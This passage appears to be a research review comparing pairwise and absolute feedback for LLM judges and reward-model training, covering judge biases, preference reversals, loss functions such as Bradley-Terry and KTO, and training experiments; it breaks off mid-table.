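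The test with broken formatting rules is more convincing. It had a correct verdict, and a judge that gave both answers the same score would not have reached it, so ties can't explain why scoring stayed accurate. But the criterion suited scoring, because a judge can count paragraphs and look for keywords without seeing a second answer. Scoring might do worse when the judge has to check an obscure fact or notice a missing warning, which is harder with only one answer to look at.

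The ordinary pairs have the opposite problem, because people produced the MT-Bench labels by comparing answers, which gives an advantage to an AI judge that also compares. If seeing two answers together leads both people and AI judges to reward extra detail, they will agree more often whether or not the more detailed answer is better. The trick pairs avoid most of this problem because it is usually clear whether an answer follows the instruction.

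Ties probably also explain why pairwise comparison's lead over absolute scoring grew on MT-Bench, from 9 points with GPT-3.5 to 17 with GPT-4o, but shrank on RewardBench. For MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the whole-number scores the judges wrote down, which are often the same for two good answers. For RewardBench, they used probability-weighted scores, and there were no ties to predict. The two benchmarks contain different pairs, so this isn't a controlled test, but it's very unlikely that GPT-4o is worse at scoring than GPT-3.5.

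A finer scale should reduce the problem, and newer judges seem able to use one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten current reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Their ratings missed the human average by 0.44 points on a seven-point range when they used scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and by 0.55 when they used seven-step scales.

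AI judges are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the highest reliability that a benchmark can reach by adding more questions, where 1 is perfect. This maximum was between 0.60 and 0.80 when judges scored single answers against a rubric. When they compared answers, it was above 0.82, even at the bottom of the margin of error and with the 2023 models left out. But comparison also introduced a position bias. The answer shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 points, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. A judge can also be perfectly reliable without being accurate, for example if it always prefers confident prose.

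Comparisons can also contradict each other in a way that scores can't. If a judge scores A above B and B above C, then A is above C. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare three answers in pairs, the larger model's verdicts broke this rule 7.6% of the time and the smaller model's 10.8%. When the models ranked three answers together, swapping the third answer for another changed the order of the first two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the order in which the answers were presented. So an AI judge's preference between two answers can depend on which other answers it sees, although some of these changes are presumably noise.

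### Who wrote it, and who liked it

The tests described so far changed the answers being judged. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) kept the texts the same and changed the information around them. The study tested three judges from 2026 (Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider) that return a choice or a score without an explanation. They made a total of 702,000 judgments on jokes, helpful answers and summaries.

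Labelling one text as human-written and the other as AI-written shifted choices towards the text labelled human in almost every case. The largest shift was 32 percentage points, in Clef's choices between summaries. The same kind of label moved scores by at most 1.6% of the scale. This looks like the pattern Tripathi and colleagues found, where an irrelevant cue affected choices but not scores.

Endorsements did not follow that pattern. Agrawal and Mamidi told the judges that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and instructed them to judge only the text. This shifted choices by 4 to 28 points. In the scoring format, telling judges that readers had rated a text highly instead of poorly raised its score by 3% to 21% of the scale. Jev's judgments of helpfulness moved slightly more in scoring (16.5% of the scale) than in choosing (13.7 points). The units differ, and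 the two formats used different texts, so small differences mean little. Still, the results show that irrelevant information can shift scores too.

Both formats had weaknesses. In pairwise comparisons, Clef picked the same answer in 68% of pairs whether it was asked which was more helpful or which was less helpful. Absolute scores shifted with the wording of the scale. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced the original four-level scale for jokes with a seven-level one, Jev's scores dropped by 7.6% of the range, although the ranking of the jokes hardly changed.

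### Cultural and moral values

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents evidence about cultural and moral values, which are closer to the everyday meaning of "values" than attribute weights are. It cites the psychology of joint and separate evaluation as a reason to expect the format to matter.

GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to make pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. In the comparative format, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how strongly they preferred one letter to the other on a five-point scale. In the absolute format, they rated how likely they were to select each candidate, also out of five, and Khan and colleagues took the difference between the two ratings.

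The table shows the effects of this change and two others: giving the model a different role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) and asking it to explain its reasoning first. An asterisk marks effects that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Cultural dimension | Comparing or rating | Change of role | Explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.293* | 0.178 |
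| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The feedback format made a detectable difference on three of the six dimensions. On five of the six, changing the role and asking for an explanation each had a larger effect than the format. Khan and colleagues calculated these effects in slightly different ways, so their sizes are only roughly comparable, but the format was clearly not the main influence on which culture a model seemed to favour.

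It is also unclear which part of the format was responsible. Khan and colleagues write that they presented the same pairs of letters and asked for independent ratings of each. If the model saw both letters at once, only the evaluation scale changed, and the experiment didn't test evaluation mode. The ratings clustered near neutral while the comparisons were more extreme, but ties could also produce that pattern, since a model that gives both letters a 4 records no preference.

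Allowing ties can change an AI judge's verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues used questions that forced GPT-4o to choose whom to save, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. In a follow-up, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about pairs from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some nationalities over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Both versions were comparisons, so the evaluation mode stayed the same. A comparison that doesn't allow ties can evidently produce a ranking even when the judge would choose a tie if it could.

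### The price of one and the gap between two

A cleaner test has models answer in the same units in both formats, as Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did with dollars in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a brief description of what a traveller or tenant wanted, such as a short flight at a reasonable price. For one type of question, the models estimated the most that this person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. For the other, they saw two offers with listed prices and estimated how much to add to or subtract from the second price to make the person indifferent between them.

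A model's separate valuations of two options should agree with its direct comparison of them. In an invented example, a model estimates that a person would pay up to $380 for flight A and $450 for flight B. The airline charges $300 for A and $360 for B, so A is worth $80 more than its price and B $90 more, which puts B ahead by $10. If the same model sees both offers together and estimates that B would have to be $15 cheaper to match A, then A is ahead by $15. The two formats differ by $25 and favour different flights.

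Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages. They counted a reversal only if the two formats favoured different offers, each by more than random variation could explain. The human studies of AI answers lack this kind of check. The table covers 48 pairs per model.

| Model | Formats gave detectably different gaps | Formats favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 |
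| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 |

Across the six models, the two formats disagreed about the size of the gap in 73% of cases and about which offer was better in 7%. Reversals were rarer when all the questions were comparisons. Ford and colleagues checked whether a direct comparison of two offers matched the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer, and the two results favoured opposite offers in only 7 of 576 cases, or about 1%.

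The mismatches were sometimes large. Ford and colleagues found the single set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, then measured the typical remaining error. Depending on the model, it was $8 to $18 for flights and $38 to $142 for a month's rent, or 2% to 6% of the listed prices. For hotel rooms it was $104 to $247, or 19% to 45%. Yet only one of the 19 reversals involved hotels, while 12 involved flights. How much a model values two options can change a lot without changing which one it prefers, as with people's offers in the repeat of the programmer study.

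These reversals held up on repetition and occurred in models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8. But the models saw prices only when comparing two offers, not when judging a single one. A listed price is some evidence of what such a room normally costs, and a model might reasonably take that into account. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent. Ford and colleagues didn't estimate how much weight the models gave to travel time or star rating in each format, so their results show that verdicts change but not which qualities count for more in comparisons.

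In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about the value of cleaner water and applied the checks that economists use on human respondents. The two newest models passed every test of economic theory that could be scored, such as whether they would pay more for a bigger improvement. But they differed on convergent validity, the degree to which separate ways of measuring the same value agree. So sensible answers within one format apparently don't guarantee agreement between formats.

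### Does less look better to a language model?

Researchers have also given language models half of one of the original psychology experiments. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 how generous a friend was for giving either an expensive scarf or a coat that was cheap for a coat but cost more than the scarf. The model rated the scarf giver as more generous, as people do. The effect was 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 in Hsee's original study and 0.78 in a large replication.

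The size of the difference is misleading because GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary, so when they barely vary, even a small difference between two groups equals many standard deviations. Park and colleagues noticed the same uniformity in other studies, where the model answered questions of taste or politics as if they had one correct answer. Some of these answers reversed when the options appeared in a different order. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included the scarf example, since Hsee's paper was 25 years old by then.

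Park and colleagues never showed the model both presents together. Demonstrating a joint-separate reversal requires both separate and side-by-side judgments. They found that the model overvalued the lesser present when judging it alone, but they didn't test whether a comparison would correct this.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did test much newer models in both modes, though on probabilities instead of presents. It described invented people, such as Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The models estimated how likely Tomasz was to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he was to both drive one and belong to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first, but people often rate such combinations as more likely because the added detail fits the description.

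GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates for the combination, relative to the unlikely event alone, when they answered all the questions in one prompt instead of separate prompts. The differences were between 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points. The scale was the same throughout, so the effect comes from asking the questions together or separately, but it is smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. A model that answers everything at once can also use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

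### Does evaluability explain the pattern?

Evaluability may explain the style results. A judge can check formatting rules in one answer, so comparison adds nothing. Assertiveness is harder to judge without another answer beside it, so comparison should give tone more weight, as Tripathi and colleagues found.

A simpler explanation fits at least as well. Judges that compare two answers almost always pick a winner, so when the answers are equal on the stated criterion, the judges choose based on some other difference. This would explain why the assertive tone did the most damage when the flawed answer had broken only one or two rules. It also explains the effect of authorship labels better than evaluability does. Whether a text is by a human or an AI is a yes-or-no fact that a judge can read off a single label, so evaluability gives no obvious reason why the label would move choices by up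 to 32 points but scores by less than 2.

Tie-breaking can't fully explain the difference either. In the trick pairs, GPT-3.5 often identified the decisive flaw and still chose the flawed answer. Jeong and colleagues suggest that judges simplify a comparison by focusing on superficial features, as people do when a decision gets complicated. But in those cases GPT-3.5 hadn't overlooked the flaw. Either it gave the flaw too little weight or its verdict had little to do with its explanation, which is plausible for a model from 2023.

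Evidence from stronger judges is inconclusive. If they know more about what good answers look like, evaluability predicts a smaller difference between formats. Jeong and colleagues found one, but any two methods must converge as both approach 100% accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues found no benefit from size in judges of the same generation. Among the 2026 models that Ford and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals and GPT-5.5 had among the fewest. Nobody seems to have repeated the restyled-answer or trick-pair experiments on the judges that developers use in late 2026, most of which reason at length before giving a verdict.

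Researchers could test evaluability directly the way Hsee did with CD changers, where adding one sentence about the normal range of distortion removed the reversal. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that similar reference information for scoring, consisting of examples and a description of each point on the scale, reduced judges' average bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference for sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so the information helped with the quality that is harder to judge. The study didn't include pairwise comparisons, so it remains unknown whether such information would make verdicts in the two formats more alike.

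If scores for restyled answers resist an assertive tone only because the judge can't tell how assertive a single answer is, as evaluability suggests, then telling it what a typical answer sounds like should make its scores easier to sway. If comparisons go wrong because of tie-breaking, that information should make little difference, and a judge that was more willing to declare a tie would do better. Omissions would provide a second test, because AI judges often miss them in a single text. Evaluability predicts that a judge would notice an omission if it saw a fuller answer alongside. Tie-breaking gives no reason to expect comparison to help when the judge has been told to look for the omission.

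## What does the format change even when the verdicts agree?

The two formats can teach a model different values even if they always produce the same winner, because scores also record how good each answer is and how much better one is than the other. Whether this extra information affects the trained model depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### The two loss functions

For one comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is

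loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater chose, y₂ is the answer the rater rejected, and r(x, y) is the reward the model gives to answer y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the rater would choose y₁. If the chosen answer's reward is 3 points higher, that probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it is 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05.

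For absolute scores, developers usually use a regression loss, the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)².

Here s is the rater's score for y, the only answer in the formula. If the model gives a reward of 4.5 to an answer that the rater scored 4, the loss is 0.25.

### Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt

Suppose a rater scores the correct Everest answer 4 and the incorrect one 2, and prefers the correct one when comparing them. One reward model gives the answers rewards of 4 and 2. Another gives them 14 and 12.

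| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Bradley-Terry loss | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 4 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Second reward model | 14 | 12 | 0.13 | 200 |

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. That constant can be different for every prompt. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, which describes an NVIDIA dataset of rated answers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because several reward functions can fit the same data equally well even when the data are unlimited, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

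In the follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons gave benchmark answers rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. An answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Their models trained on ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, mostly gave rewards within that range.

The constant is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-n selection returns the same answer with or without it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that it also can't change which model is best overall, because adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to a prompt raises every model's total equally. But the constant does matter when a developer applies a fixed threshold, for example by discarding every training example with a reward below 3.

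### How the level can change an attribute weight

Absolute scores fix the level of the rewards, but the reward model has to account for differences in level between prompts. If it can't, it may learn the wrong attribute weights. For example, a rater might score two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one.

| Question | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 words | 4 |
| Easy | 100 words | 5 |
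| Hard | 300 words | 2 |
| Hard | 350 words | 3 |

On each question, the longer answer is one point better. Suppose a developer trains a reward model whose only input is answer length. If the developer fits it to the differences between answers to the same question, it learns that 50 extra words raise the score by 1 point. If the developer fits it to the scores themselves, it learns that 50 extra words lower the score by about 0.35 points, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. The two models treat length in opposite ways even though the rater was consistent. A real reward model also gets the question as input and can learn that it is hard, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

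Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this choice mathematically. They start with numerical scores for several answers to each prompt and compare two methods. One fits the scores directly, and the other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. They assume that each true score is the sum of two parts:

true score = f(x, y) + b(x).

A score can be split into a part that depends on the answer, which the reward model can learn, and a part b(x) that depends only on the prompt, which the model may be unable to represent. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes b(x). When the reward model is chosen from a finite set of functions, Lee and colleagues' bound on the error of fitting scores directly includes a term for the part the model can't represent, and collecting more data doesn't shrink that term. Their bound for fitting differences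 has no such term.

Neither method is always better when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because subtraction also removes useful information. Suppose a model flatters the user in every answer to some prompts and in no answer to others. Differences between answers to the same prompt then contain no information about flattery, whereas absolute scores might show that the flattering answers are worse. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers to each, Lee and colleagues found that direct fitting did better when there was no prompt-level shift. When few answers differed from the others in the quality that mattered, fitting differences did worse when the shift was small but better when it was large.

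They also tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model to 1,000 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. They measured regret, or how far the answer a method picks falls short of the best one available. With 512 scored answers per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%, depending on the reward model. The advantage was statistically clear for all three only with 64 or more answers per prompt, far more than human raters normally score.

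Two of the three reward models were Skywork models trained on comparisons, so their scores included an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which suited the differencing method. But the largest improvement came with the third, ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings. Lee and colleagues used squared errors for both methods and left the Bradley-Terry loss to future work.

### One medical error against two small improvements

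Scores also show how large a difference is. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three pairwise comparisons. But if fixing the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the best available model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts. Two developers agree that Model A is better on the first prompt and Model B is better on the second, so their choices produce identical data. But one developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. An algorithm given identical data must return the same model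 to both, so one developer gets the model they consider worse overall.

The theorem only matters if training forces such trade-offs. If one of the available models gave the best answer to every prompt, choices would be enough to identify it. To check for trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began. Training helps some prompts at the expense of others, although a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer got worse.

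Bradley-Terry training may recover the size of the gap between two answers by inferring it from how often raters choose each one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if one person's choices were random as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, many repeated comparisons would reveal how much that person valued each answer, up to a constant. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair. But a reward model can learn from thousands of similar pairs, so the objection isn't decisive.

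Their other, stronger objection is that how often people choose an answer may reflect how obvious the difference is rather than how much it matters. If 99% of raters reject an answer with a glaring spelling mistake and 99% reject one with dangerous medical advice, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a score gap of about 4.6. Pooling raters makes this worse. If 70% choose A, every rater might slightly prefer A, or 70% might love A while the rest hate it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that raters can't be sorted into groups with similar preferences when the data don't identify them and each may have made only one comparison.

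Pairwise training can teach a model to overvalue qualities that reliably win comparisons but matter little, such as tidy formatting, even if every verdict is right.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in judging AI answers, and collected prices for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers saw both answers, put the better one on top and typed in a hypothetical price. For part of the dataset, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. The labelers reported that giving a value took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

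One label put a value of 6.34 on replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper answer about data structures. Another put a value of 0.13 on replacing a chatty explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one. A dataset that recorded only choices would count each replacement as one win.

To train on the prices, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with

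loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − w)²,

where w is the price of moving from y₂ to y₁. Adding a constant to both rewards still makes no difference. The prices therefore give the model the size of each gap but not the level.

These labels are cardinal, meaning that the size of the number matters, but they are also comparative. Each labeler judged the two answers together, as in an ordinary choice, and only the scale differed. Any benefit comes from asking how much better one answer is, so it isn't evidence for rating answers one at a time. Pricing each answer separately might not give the same gaps, since Ford and colleagues found that language models' prices for single options were often inconsistent with their direct comparisons.

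A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. It had an advantage, because it had trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. Still, the improvement shows that the prices weren't just noise added to the choices.

A small experiment tested the theorem more directly. Whitfill and Slocum had labelers judge two models that differed on only three prompts and then say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, an algorithm that used the prices picked a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for one that used choices. The two algorithms picked different models in only 48 cases. In those, the prices led to an acceptable pick 91.7% of the time and the choices 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because either pick was acceptable if the labeler had no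 preference.)

In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the labelers with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A language model trained on the exact gaps between answers' scores ended with a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which answer won. This shows what perfectly measured gaps could achieve, but the prices human labelers give are much less exact.

Finally, they trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the human labels, either choices or prices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted held-out pairs by whether the better answer was better mainly in substance or style. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer that people preferred.

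| Held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Overall accuracy was practically the same, but the model trained on prices did better on substance and much worse on style. This fits the idea that labels with the same winners can produce different attribute weights. However, when the answers differed in substance, both models favoured the worse one more than half the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures.

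The results also depended heavily on β, a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. On all pairs, training on prices gave a lead of 15 percentage points at the lowest β, half a point at the middle value used in the table, and zero at the highest. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the model trained on prices won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the model trained on choices won 3.8%. Their scores on tests of factual knowledge hardly differed.

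### Can raters give meaningful numbers?

Developers have often avoided numerical feedback because people use scales differently. Suppose a harsh rater would score two answers 3 and 2, and a lenient rater would score them 5 and 4. If the harsh rater scores only the better answer and the lenient rater only the worse one, the worse answer gets the higher score, 4 to 3. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers, so that person's harshness cancels out.

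Whitfill and Slocum keep this advantage by asking labelers to price the difference between the two options in a pair. They also divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation, so that people who tend to name large sums don't dominate. This scaling can't make labelers agree about what is important, and agreement on a small shared set of pairs was only about 67%.

Ordinary star ratings aren't truly cardinal either, as Whitfill and Slocum stress. The step from 1 to 2 might remove a dangerous error while the step from 4 to 5 improves the wording, but squared error treats them as equal. The biggest difference a rater can record on a five-point scale is only four times the smallest, while the real ratio in the medical example is 500 to 1. The theorem therefore supports measuring the size of differences, which a five-point rating does badly.

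Careful data collection can make ratings more consistent. For the original HelpSteer2 dataset, about 1,000 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues had each annotator score both answers to a prompt, one after the other, because early analysis suggested that this improved calibration. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect, after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and dropped ratings that were far from the others. They excluded about half of all annotations, so some of the increase came from deleting disagreements.

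Initial agreement was also low when annotators gave preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators said which answer was better and by how much. Their agreement was initially 0.489, and similar filtering raised it to 0.878.

### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two loss functions, because it has both ratings and pairwise choices for the same answers. It doesn't test how annotators rate an answer without seeing the other, because they had both available throughout.

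Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on either the ratings or the choices and tested them on RewardBench. One version of the Bradley-Terry loss used only which response won. Another multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the annotators preferred the winner.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0% |
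| Choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength of preference | 93.7% |

Ratings beat plain choices by 1.5 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared once the loss accounted for the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. This agrees with Whitfill and Slocum's argument that the information missing from plain choices is the size of the difference. But one way of adding strength, which required a larger gap between the rewards for stronger preferences, scored 91.5%, the same as plain choices.

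The differences are small, and differences of a point or so are hard to trust because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to pick the best version of each model. RewardBench also measures only how often the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward, so it can't detect changes in the level of the rewards or in the size of the gap between them.

Models with similar overall accuracy had different strengths. The model trained on plain choices was better at telling correct maths and code from incorrect (97.9%, against 95.8% for the model trained on ratings) but worse on safety (90.5% against 94.6%).

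The choices also contained information that the ratings lacked, partly because annotators often preferred one of two answers with equal scores. Wang and colleagues continued training the ratings-trained model on pairs. Pairs derived from the ratings left its accuracy almost unchanged at 92.9%, while direct choices raised it to 93.7%. They also used each kind of pair to train a chat model with DPO. The model trained on direct choices did better on all three benchmarks and wrote slightly shorter answers, averaging 1,502 characters instead of 1,609.

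The shorter answers may come from the annotators' instructions rather than the format. The instructions for choosing between two answers told annotators to pick the shorter one if the two were otherwise tied. They also ranked instruction-following first, correctness second and formatting third. Such instructions can set attribute weights directly, so they may also explain a difference between models trained on the two kinds of label.

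Ratings can make attribute weights explicit too. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. For some of their training, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the predicted scores as

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with no credit for verbosity. They argue that predicting verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. A developer could also ask for a comparison on each quality, so this benefit isn't unique to absolute feedback.

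### Learning from a thumbs up or down

A thumbs up or down shows whether an answer is acceptable but not by how much, so fixing a medical error and improving a sentence can earn the same thumbs up.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Like DPO, KTO trains the language model without a separate reward model. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, gives the loss in two parts:

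- for a thumbs up, loss = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- for a thumbs down, loss = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point, z₀, estimates how far the model has moved overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable answers.

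For example, if β and both weights are 1, r is 2, and z₀ is 1, then σ(1) is 0.73. The loss is 0.27 for an answer with a thumbs up and 0.73 for one with a thumbs down. Training lowers the loss by making liked answers more likely relative to the reference point and disliked answers less likely.

With absolute feedback, two good answers to the same prompt can both count as good, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss always treats one as the loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same pairwise choices but imply different values for individual answers if the reference point stays fixed.

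The weights λ_D and λ_U also let a developer decide whether thumbs up or thumbs down count more. If there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting each thumbs up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs down. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding bad outputs is more important than producing good ones, they suggest giving the thumbs down more weight in total.

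Labels that strongly contradict the model have little influence in KTO, because the logistic curve is flat at both ends. This protects the model from mislabeled examples, but the model could also fail to learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

In most of the KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference pairs and labeled each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, rather than using real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The experiments are therefore a poor test of absolute feedback, but they help show whether the loss function matters when the verdicts are identical. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. When the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs, KTO still reached 50.0%.

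Results for general quality were closer. On another dataset, GPT-4 picked the KTO model's answers over reference answers 65.2% of the time and the DPO model's 60.0% of the time, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since adapted KTO to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

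The choice of loss also affected the length of answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped the usual first stage of training on example answers, DPO made the models' answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. Training with KTO on the same preferred and rejected answers kept the average length about the same.

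## Do models trained on the two kinds of feedback behave differently?

Models trained on the two kinds of feedback probably behave differently, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the feedback format. The best-controlled experiments use small models and mostly measure which answers win comparisons, not whether the answers became more accurate, longer or warmer. Companies have described such changes in their products, but in those cases the people giving the feedback usually changed along with the format.

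### Picking the best of 64 answers

Bansal and colleagues, who found that ratings and choices often conflict, also tested the effect of training on each. They trained one reward model on 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its 46,500 comparisons, leaving out ties. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the answer each reward model scored highest.

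People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some compared the two answers, and others rated one answer at a time. Without selection, Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time in these comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Selection raised this to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

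| How people judged the answers | Gain with the ratings-trained reward | Gain with the comparison-trained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating single answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good when people compare, and slightly worse when people rate.

Bansal and colleagues chart error bars but don't give their values. With 553 instructions, a win rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a margin of nearly 6. The 5.9-point lead in comparisons is therefore at the edge of what chance could produce, and the 0.7-point lead in ratings could easily be chance. The true margins are probably a bit smaller, because ties count as half and both reward models faced the same instructions. Even so, the human results show an advantage for comparisons that disappears when people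 rate answers instead of comparing them, but not that people who rate answers prefer the ratings-trained selection.

Ties could explain some of that, because ratings produce more of them and each tie moves a win rate towards 50%. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, Alpaca's unselected answers had a win rate of 36.9% from comparisons and 41.9% from ratings. This effect would shrink the 11.2-point gain, but it should also have shrunk the 5.3-point gain, which barely changed.

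### Does the pattern come from the labels or the loss?

The two reward models differed in their loss as well as their labels, since the one trained on scores used squared error and the one trained on pairs used the Bradley-Terry loss. Bansal and colleagues therefore converted GPT-3.5's scores into pairs and trained another reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the reward model for these tests.

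They also fine-tuned two copies of the chat model, Alpaca-7B, on selected answers to 5,000 instructions, then sampled one answer from each copy for each test instruction. The table shows each copy's win rate against DaVinci-003, as judged by GPT-3.5.

| Test | Compared: trained on ratings | Compared: trained on comparisons | Scored: trained on ratings | Scored: trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
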